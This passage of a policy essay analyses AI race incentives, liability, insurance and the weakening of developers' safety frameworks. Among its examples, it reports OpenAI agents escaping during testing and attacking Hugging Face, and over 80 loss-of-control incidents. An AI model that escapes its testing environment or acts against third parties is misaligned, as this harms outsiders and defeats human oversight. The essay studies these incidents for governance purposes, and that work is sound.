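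Unequal states can end up in Subversion, where the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the front-runner would win 88% of contests in which both pause. It then prefers to pause, even alone, once the harm from losing control is 1.4 times the value of the prize. The laggard keeps racing until the harm reaches 3.6 times that value, because racing while the front-runner pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A wider lead makes the laggard less likely to win but raises the level of harm at which it stops racing. Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express in 2026, concludes that Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when export controls reduce its supply of chips.

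Roussel and colleagues think governments have grown more afraid, citing expert statements, polls and the AI safety institutes created in 2023 and 2024. This is weak evidence for the value of C, which depends on how national leaders weigh a disaster against a safe win. Sinha quotes President Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI, wins", which implies that the winner's advantage is close to its maximum.

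### When fear does not slow the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a bleaker result, that a greater catastrophe does not deter anyone. Suppose that deploying a system costs 1, that the system is safe with 85% probability, and that each of two competitors would lose 10 in a disaster. Each then has an expected loss of 1.5 from disaster, whichever deploys first. If the prize is worth 2, the leader expects 0.85 × 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.8. The follower gets none of the prize and still bears the risk, so it expects −1.5. Both would therefore rather lead than follow, even though the leader also expects a loss.

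The harm from a disaster counts equally against going first and following, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Going first is better than following whenever the prize exceeds 1.18, but the leader expects a gain only when the prize exceeds 2.94. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

The two models differ on what waiting achieves. In Tan's model, a competitor that waits prevents nothing, because the other deploys an equally dangerous system. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a pause makes the pausing side's own AI safe. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, from the research organisation RAND, presents a model in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. This model differs from Tan's in a similar way, and Tan's explanation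 is that the RAND researchers describe a choice before the race begins, while Tan describes one in the middle of it. If that explanation is right, the rewards are easier to change early.

Fear can even speed up the race if each side believes it is the safer one. In the example above, a developer that believes its rival's system is only 75% safe would rather go first, no matter how small the prize is. Campaigns to raise awareness of the danger could therefore backfire among developers that distrust each other.

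### Liability and California's case against OpenAI

Legal liability raises the expected cost of haste by making a company pay for the harm it causes others. It is especially useful when the victims are not customers. A customer whose AI agent misbehaves can buy a different one, but Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, had no such choice. Sinha argues that customers' decisions don't penalize companies for this kind of harm and that liability is the right way to address it.

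California is now testing this approach in court. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* of 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The office argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments. One claim rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other treats OpenAI's conduct as a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a whole community.

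The fines alone would probably not change OpenAI's choice. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named OpenAI entities, the fines would total $400,000. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $400,000 every three minutes.

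A court could count violations differently. In an earlier California case over pelvic mesh implants, judges counted each misleading communication separately, and Johnson & Johnson's penalty came to about $302 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would reduce the 5 in the payoff table. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is asking for court orders as well, which could force the company to monitor its models and secure its testing environments. Such an order would do more than a small fine, because breaking it could bring further sanctions.

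OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The reply doesn't answer the allegations, but it points to a problem with suing one company at a time. If only one developer in the game faces a penalty above 2, it becomes careful and earns 1, while its unpunished rival earns 5.

A private lawsuit from the same month avoids this. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profit groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law the state used, and seek a court order against all five. This is closer to a process-level intervention, though it can't bind a developer outside the court's reach.

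Detection is a harder problem. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI, and the state complains that it has refused to describe them in detail. If courts fine companies for each incident they disclose, companies have an incentive to look less closely. Lower penalties for prompt disclosure, and much higher ones for concealment, would reduce that incentive.

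The government that brings the case may also have mixed motives. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026. Half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. This interest did not stop Bonta from suing, but it could affect how far California is willing to go.

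No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI had already strengthened its safeguards after the attack, and the effect of the lawsuit would be hard to separate from that of the embarrassment.

### Paying before the accident

Liability comes too late if the accident destroys the company, the court or the people who would have sued. Tan therefore proposes that a developer post a bond or deposit money with an independent custodian before deployment. The developer would forfeit the money if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

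The deposit has to equal twice one competitor's loss from the disaster to make a developer as cautious as a society made up of the two competitors would want. With the numbers used earlier, that is 20. Tan concedes that nobody could post such a sum for a global catastrophe and recommends the method mainly for severe but survivable accidents. A smaller deposit would still help, though a developer might willingly forfeit it if the winner takes everything. The calculation counts only the two competitors' losses, and including everyone else's would make the sum far larger.

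Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a "windfall clause" under which a successful developer gives up part of its profits. In the same example, the loser would have to receive 37.5% of the prize to remove the pressure to deploy too early. A developer could avoid sharing by moving profits to another company or refusing to pay. The authorities might be unable to enforce the clause if the developer's AI had made it more powerful than they are.

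Compulsory insurance also makes developers pay in advance. They face a regular premium instead of a small chance of ruin, and an insurer that charges careful companies less gives them a reason to be careful every year. The insurer also has its own money at stake when it inspects them. Compulsory insurance changes the same payoff as liability does, and it partly solves the problem of companies that can't pay their fines.

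National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's IPO prospectus, in which Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers are also retreating from smaller risks. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 clauses excluding generative AI that insurers had filed for general liability policies by mid-2026. Some specialised AI policies cover only a model that the customer has declared, and only for its declared purpose, so they may not cover an agent that escapes from a test and attacks a third party.

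Nuclear accident insurance is a possible model for AI. American law requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a common pool of roughly $16 billion if one of them has an accident too large for its own policy. This gives each operator a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. But the law limits what the operators owe, so the public carries the risk above the limit. A similar scheme for AI could fail if companies lobbied for a low limit or bought policies that excluded the most dangerous uses.

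### Taxes, subsidies and government contracts

Liability and insurance deal with accidents. Gradual disempowerment can occur without an accident, so it calls for making it less profitable to replace people, for example by taxing automation.

The US tax system arguably rewards automation rather than caution. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that the country taxed labour at over 25%, but software and equipment at about 5% after recent cuts. A company could therefore save money by replacing a worker with a slightly less productive machine. In their economic model, the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%. They studied the automation of the 2010s, and the effect could be very different with AI that can do most office work.

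Removing this advantage is easier than defining a new tax. A tax on robots would miss software, and a tax on AI would have to distinguish a system that replaces an accountant from one that proofreads the accountant's reports. Companies could also relabel their products, buy automated services from abroad, or move abroad. Anthropic already lists AI-specific taxes among its business risks, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, so it evidently thinks they could affect its profits.

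Subsidies for human participation raise the payoff from keeping people in a process. A government could, for example, pay part of the wages of employees who review an insurer's rejected claims. Suppose this review costs each of two competing insurers 2 units more than automation, and the subsidy covers 2.5. Each insurer then gains by keeping the review and doesn't have to trust the other. The insurers could still employ reviewers who approve everything, so payment would have to depend on the quality of the review, for instance on whether reviewers catch errors that inspectors plant. The subsidy would also have to grow as AI became cheaper, because it has to cover the gap between the costs of human and machine labour.

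Governments can also reward care when they buy AI. Procurement rules might require suppliers to pass independent safety tests, so that taking care would help a company win contracts. In 2025 the US defence department awarded four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even $200 million is only about 1% of what Anthropic earned in a single quarter a year later, so such contracts are unlikely to outweigh a large lead in the commercial market. A rule that covered hospitals, schools and every company that sells to the government would matter more. Suppliers could still offer the state a carefully tested product while taking risks with the unreleased models they use themselves. The state's priorities can also change, and Sinha notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026.

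### Promises that depend on a rival

A company can change its rival's payoff by promising to be careful only as long as the rival is. If both make binding promises like this, neither can get the payoff of 5 for rushing while the other is careful. If either breaks the deal, both rush and get 2 each, so each prefers to keep it and get 3.

If no court can enforce the promise, the companies need to compete repeatedly for it to hold. Suppose each company stays careful until the other is hasty, then stays hasty for good. A company that cheats gains 2 units once and loses 1 in every later round. Cheating therefore brings no net gain on average if, after each round, the chance of another is at least two-thirds. The arrangement fails if a company expects the next release to decide the contest, because its rival would have no later round in which to retaliate.

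Companies can also use conditional promises as an excuse not to act. Any company can say that it would be careful if the others were, and if the condition is never met, it never has to do anything. Anthropic's position on pacing, the deliberate slowing of the most capable models, is partly conditional in this way. According to Mowshowitz, its prospectus commits it to accepting outside evaluators whether or not others do, but postpones the other measures until the whole industry takes part. To be useful, such a promise needs a clear trigger, such as a list of companies that must sign by a certain date, and someone outside the company to judge whether the condition has been met. Even then, the promise may not hold, because companies have weakened safety promises that made it harder for them to compete.

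### Punishment in the laboratory

Public goods experiments suggest that penalties can sustain cooperation. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens. Players could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. Contributing one token earned the group 1.6 tokens but cost the contributor a net 0.6, so a selfish player would contribute nothing.

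When players met new partners in every round, they contributed about 19% of their tokens on average. Contributions rose to about 58% when players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. In groups that stayed together, this option raised contributions from about 38% to 85%. Players punished free-riders even when they would never meet them again and had nothing to gain from it.

Punishment works better in some places than in others. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar experiment in 16 cities (*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, 2008). When punishment was available, players contributed an average of 18 of their 20 tokens in Boston but fewer than 6 in Athens. In some cities, many players punished people who had contributed more than they had. AI companies might do something similar by using their influence over regulators against a cautious competitor.

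Another experiment included a shared disaster. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave students in groups of six €40 each and asked each group to collect €120 over ten rounds. If a group failed, its members lost their remaining money with a fixed probability. Five of ten groups reached the target when that probability was 90%, one of ten at 50%, and none at 10%. At 10%, a selfish player does better by contributing nothing, and keeping an expected €36, than by paying a fair share and keeping €20. At 90%, paying a fair share was much better for each player, but half the groups still failed. A high risk of loss made cooperation more likely but far from certain, which counts somewhat against Tan's claim that a shared disaster has no deterrent effect.

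AI development is a harder case than these games. The players could see exactly what the others had contributed, whereas people outside an AI company can rarely see how careful it is. Everyone who suffered from free-riding could also punish it. The players had several rounds to learn, and lost at most a few dozen euros. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that penalties can change behaviour among people who watch each other, but weak evidence about a contest whose first serious failure may be irreversible.

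### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better test of whether rewards can change how rival countries and companies behave. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community initially signed it. It now has 198 parties, including every UN member, and they have phased out about 99% of the controlled substances.

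The treaty's designers worried that factories would move to countries that stayed outside, so they required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members from 1990, and later to stop exporting to them. Members also had to restrict imports of products containing CFCs. A country outside the treaty could still produce the chemicals, but it lost more of its market each time another country joined. Poorer members received help with the cost of switching to substitutes, which made joining more attractive.

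The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because the United States, the largest producer of the chemicals it restricted, had good reason to act whatever other countries did. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reproduces American government estimates that the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion by restricting the chemicals on its own, at a cost of about $21 billion. Trade limits were needed only to persuade countries with less to gain. No leading AI company or country appears to see such a large advantage in slowing down alone.

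Cheating was also easier to detect. In 2018, scientists sampling the air at remote stations reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen by about 25% since 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. AI leaves no such trace in the air, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI systems are much harder to count than planes or missiles. The ozone layer could also recover from several years of cheating, but people might not be able to correct the release of an uncontrollable AI.

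Members of a similar agreement on AI could bar developers that refused inspection from selling in their markets. This would probably work best against companies that depend on selling their models to businesses in many countries. It would do less to restrain a developer that gained its advantage through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. That developer could keep its best model in its own laboratory, so there would be no sales to block.

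## Why do safeguards weaken under the competition they are meant to contain?

Penalties, deposits and trade limits help only while they stay in force. Developers set most of the specific limits on the most capable AI models themselves, in published safety frameworks. A framework states which safeguards a developer will have in place before it trains or releases more capable models. The developer can also rewrite its framework, and has most reason to do so when it starts losing customers because of a safeguard.

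Safeguards can add considerably to the cost of running a model. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters that stop a model from helping people make chemical weapons and the like. The filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A rival without filters can charge less and refuse fewer legitimate requests. If the rival gains ground, the careful company can accept the loss, press for a law that binds both, or loosen its filters, which is quickest. The rival then loses its advantage and has a reason to cut something else, so the safeguard becomes one more thing the companies compete on. This is the same trap as in the game with two developers, except that here they start out careful and gradually become hasty.

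### Drifting towards the edge

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial safety, described this kind of decline in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured all the ways of running an organisation as an area with three edges. Beyond one edge the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond another the staff have more work than they can manage, and beyond the third there are accidents. Managers steer away from bankruptcy and staff steer away from overwork, and both movements tend to bring the organisation closer to accidents.

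Managers see the costs every month and staff notice every day how tired they are, but hardly anybody can see how close an accident is, because a well-designed system has several layers of protection and skipping one usually has no consequences. People get used to skipping that layer, while others in the organisation get used to skipping another for equally sensible reasons.

In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. But the company had pressed its officers to leave early, and managers had turned down captains' requests for a light on the bridge showing whether the doors were shut. A more alert crew member would have prevented this accident but left the company's ferries just as prone to another. The drift toward an accident was what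 Critch calls agent-agnostic, meaning that it did not depend on any particular person.

Anthropic's own records show a small step of this kind. In 2024, Anthropic reported on its policy page that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality testing. The explanation is plausible and nothing bad happened. Rasmussen's model would predict both, which makes it hard to use, because a sensible correction and a step towards the edge can look the same at the time. The model also doesn't predict how fast an organisation will drift, and some organisations, such as the high-reliability ones that Critch admires, manage not to drift.

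### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top" and later reported that this had partly worked (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the EU later required them by law. Anthropic also introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost.

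The promise to pause had begun to weaken by then. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, compares the first version of Anthropic's framework with the second, from October 2024. Under the second, if the safeguards for a dangerous model weren't ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and its chief executive could approve temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of the revision. Anthropic wrote in its change log that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It still promised to pause training in one situation, when the model needed stronger protection against theft than the company had in place.

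Anthropic has widened the exception that lets it loosen its restrictions in response to rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, traces the change through the policy's footnotes. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

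Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Defences strong enough to stop most states from stealing a model are now in the second category.

Anthropic gave several reasons. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Tests for dangerous abilities had given ambiguous results, so crossing a threshold did not persuade anyone else to act. The US government had lost interest in regulation. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the protections foreseen for later models. The research organisation RAND had judged that nobody could yet meet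 the highest security standard, and that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared, in which it stops and careless rivals overtake it, had not yet arisen, so it was acting on the expectation of losing ground. Its argument depends on the world being safer with Anthropic at the front, and every developer can believe that about itself. In City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, says that people at the company understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think nobody else will act responsibly.

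### What Anthropic now promises about its rivals

An appendix to the third version sets out how the company will respond to competitors once it has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress.

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
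- If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.
- If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these covers a close rival with weak safeguards, the situation that competition is most likely to produce. Both promises to delay also require strong evidence about what rivals are doing, which Anthropic acknowledges it will often lack. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because others are just as dangerous, it must publish its reasoning and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

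Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, strengthening some commitments and weakening others, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix leaves out. Later that month it gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it reduced the group guaranteed to see those reports uncensored from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It also specified that its threshold for automated research isn't crossed if AI dramatically speeds up the work but overall progress stays level because something else is slowing it down.

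A company can be careful without having promised to be. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had also set public but non-binding safety goals and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, met one in October 2026, nearly three months early. That goal was to develop an automated method for finding ways around its bioweapon filters that did at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them.

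### Honest retreat or broken promise?

Williams and Freund disliked the third version at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and the exception for rivals had always made the promise to pause conditional. Leaving the promise in place would also have given Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger costly safeguards. They would rather a company admit its limits than leave promises in place that it won't honour.

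They have serious worries about Anthropic's new policy, which starts from a lower standard and raises it if rivals improve or if Anthropic has a clear lead, whereas the old policy started from a high standard that could be lowered if rivals were lax. They fear that other companies will copy this retreat but not the new risk reports, in which Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework". They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic does.

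The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judges the change more harshly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credits Anthropic for announcing it in advance, but argues that people had relied on the old promises when making decisions. Breaking them makes later agreements harder, both among companies and between companies and governments. This damage would occur even if Anthropic were right about everything else, because a rival deciding whether to slow down has to guess whether Anthropic will keep its promises.

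On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published the statement "MisAnthropic". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports at least 80 prominent early signers. They accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that some signers want AI to advance faster and others want it to slow down. The organisers cite Anthropic's dropped promise to pause and accuse the company of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York that it claimed to support.

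Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin shortly before. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists Amodei's examples of costly caution, which include aggressive filtering of biological questions, a delayed model, refusing to sell to Chinese companies, and a clash with the US defence department. Mowshowitz agrees that these cost the company a lot.

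The two lists are compatible because a company can give up revenue for safety in several places and still retreat wherever it seems to have too much to lose. The statement is right that the safeguard weakened, but focusing on one company's character does little to show whether a replacement would have behaved better. Anthropic's competitors had already left themselves the option of a similar retreat.

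### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause is a term in a safety framework that lets a developer relax its safeguards, or judge its risks, based on what rivals do. OpenAI added one in April 2025 that allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Before adjusting them, OpenAI said it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It also said its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's.

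Google DeepMind followed in September 2025 with version 3.0 of its framework, under which it may consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Meta's 2025 framework had a milder provision, in which a model crossed the danger threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe.

The reasoning behind these clauses can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result for all of them. Suppose one model with weak safeguards gives terrorists a 5% chance of a successful attack, a second raises it to 6%, and a third to 6.5%. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would reduce the danger by only half a percentage point. If all three withdrew, the danger would fall by 6.5 points. A clause like OpenAI's at least keeps a company's safeguards stronger than those of its worst competitor, but the standard then depends on how weak that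 competitor's safeguards are.

The case for the clauses is that a fixed standard puts developers who keep it at a disadvantage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that static thresholds could do this to careful developers without making anyone safer. This argument would be more convincing if the clauses raised standards as readily as they relax them. In its appendix, Anthropic promises to match a group of rivals only when all of them are safer, while OpenAI's clause allows it to relax its safeguards if a single rival is careless.

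### Two studies of what developers promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks of twelve companies that had agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others checked them.

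Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. No company scored more than 50% for a commitment to halt development if its safeguards fell short, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. But a company that copied the best existing rule on every criterion would have scored 54%, so at least one competitor had already written down many of the commitments that others lacked.

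The scores are based on documents, not behaviour. A company may do more or less than it publishes. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the documentation it had promised. The criteria also give credit for having a threshold, even one set too high to be useful. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third, and they publish their reasons for all 780 scores.

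Their scores describe one moment, so they generally can't show whether promises get weaker, but Zhu's study, from the Oxford Internet Institute, can. Zhu collected every public version of the same twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, when it applied, how binding it was or what followed from it. Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

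Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as material changes, the share falls to just under half. The table gives Zhu's figures for the larger revisions at five companies.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | New | Changes not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
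| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 (April 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | no account published |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
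| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | no account published |

Companies gave explanations for eight of the twelve revisions, but they did not fully announce 64% of the material changes in those eight. They left out 30% entirely, and for another 34% they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed. Google DeepMind, for instance, reported that it had "sharpened" its definitions. One definition had described AI research speeding up to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate, and the new version had no number. OpenAI's list of twelve changes didn't mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing.

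Companies gave no full announcement for 70% of the changes that weakened safeguards, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. They didn't mention 33% of the weakenings and 30% of the strengthenings at all. Companies therefore seem to describe weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings, but hide only slightly more of them.

A language model did much of the coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. The model was made by Anthropic, which could be a problem in a study of Anthropic and its rivals. Three repeat runs and two other Anthropic models produced similar totals, though they often disagreed about whether a change was fully or only partly announced. Zhu released the texts and the codes so others can check them. The study also has no comparison group, and companies in other industries may revise their voluntary policies in much the same way.

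### Erosion or learning?

Some of these changes are surely improvements, since nobody in 2023 knew how to write a good framework. Counting weaker clauses can't separate learning from erosion, but the circumstances of a revision can help. A revision looks more like learning if it follows new evidence about the danger, if another measure gives similar protection, and if the company would have wanted it even without rivals. It looks more like erosion if the company removes a limit just as it reaches it.

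xAI's removal of its thresholds fits the last description. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on hacking ability, and in August it published a final version without them. The company gave no explanation, so there may have been a better reason, but outsiders have no way of knowing.

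The third version of Anthropic's policy is a mixed case. The company did learn that tests are ambiguous, and it kept its existing safeguards in place. But its main argument for dropping the promise was about competitors and politics, and would have been the same if the danger had been twice as large. The change can fairly be called weakening under competition, though Anthropic explained it openly.

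Companies sometimes strengthen their safeguards. In the table, Meta and Google DeepMind each strengthened more commitments than they weakened in April 2026, and Meta added 57. However, Meta's revision also changed its response to a high-risk model from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations", a weakening that a count of commitments can obscure. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Such differences would be hard to explain if competition weakened every company's safeguards equally. Reviewers for the same index did, however, find that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military work between 2024 and 2026.

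### Do countries loosen their rules too?

In the third version of Critch's Production Web, countries with strict rules relax them to keep up with laxer countries, where automated firms do better. Competition can therefore weaken laws as well as company policies.

Recent events in Europe partly fit this pattern. The EU's AI Act was due to impose requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight from August 2026 on suppliers of AI for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and member states agreed on one in May 2026. The requirements now begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

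The Commission's practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. It also presented the delay as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive, after Mario Draghi's 2024 report had blamed regulation for holding back European technology firms. Waiting for missing standards is reasonable, but the competitiveness argument makes the delay harder to accept as learning. The EU did not postpone its separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

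In the United States, attempts to override state AI laws have had less success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states. His executive order can't repeal a law by itself, and California's act on safety frameworks took effect a few weeks later.

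Supporters of the order argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down in their contest with China. Trump has gone further, dismissing talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Companies have also proposed federal rules. A draft bill by Anthropic, which leaked in 2026, would have replaced much state law, and Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Whether overriding state laws weakens safeguards depends on what Congress replaces them with, since one strict national law could protect people better than several weak state ones.

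Governments can also directly press a company to relax its safeguards. On the day Anthropic published the third version of its safety pledge, the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports. Anthropic refused, and in March the Pentagon blacklisted it.

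Strict rules sometimes spread instead. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how carmakers adapted to California's emission limits because they needed its customers. Other states then found it easier to adopt the same limits. Carmakers couldn't escape the limits by moving their factories, because the limits applied to all cars sold in California. Rules on the sale of AI have the same advantage. Rules on how companies train models or use them internally are easier to escape by moving, so Critch's account is more plausible for them.

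### Boeing and the borrowed inspectors

Regulators can also weaken their oversight by handing checks to the companies they regulate. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, has long let manufacturers' employees do some inspections on its behalf because it lacks the staff and expertise to do them all. From 2009, Boeing itself managed its employees who did this work.

In December 2010 Airbus launched a more economical rival to the Boeing 737. Boeing responded with the 737 MAX and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for it. The new aircraft had software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave the software out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed didn't know that Boeing had made it more powerful. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March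 2019, that killed 346 people.

The US House transport committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX (2020) cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the employees who did checks for the FAA and answered the survey, 39% perceived possible undue pressure. Weeks before the aircraft's first crash, Congress passed a law to make the FAA delegate more, partly to help American manufacturers compete. In 2020 Congress reversed course and gave the FAA more control over who does the checks.

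AI developers now do most of their own safety testing, under pressure similar to Boeing's and with less supervision. Aviation also had more than one independent regulator. China and the EU grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did because their regulators could act without waiting for the FAA. If several authorities can each keep a product out of their own market, less harm results when one of them lets its standards slip.

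### Making safeguards harder to loosen

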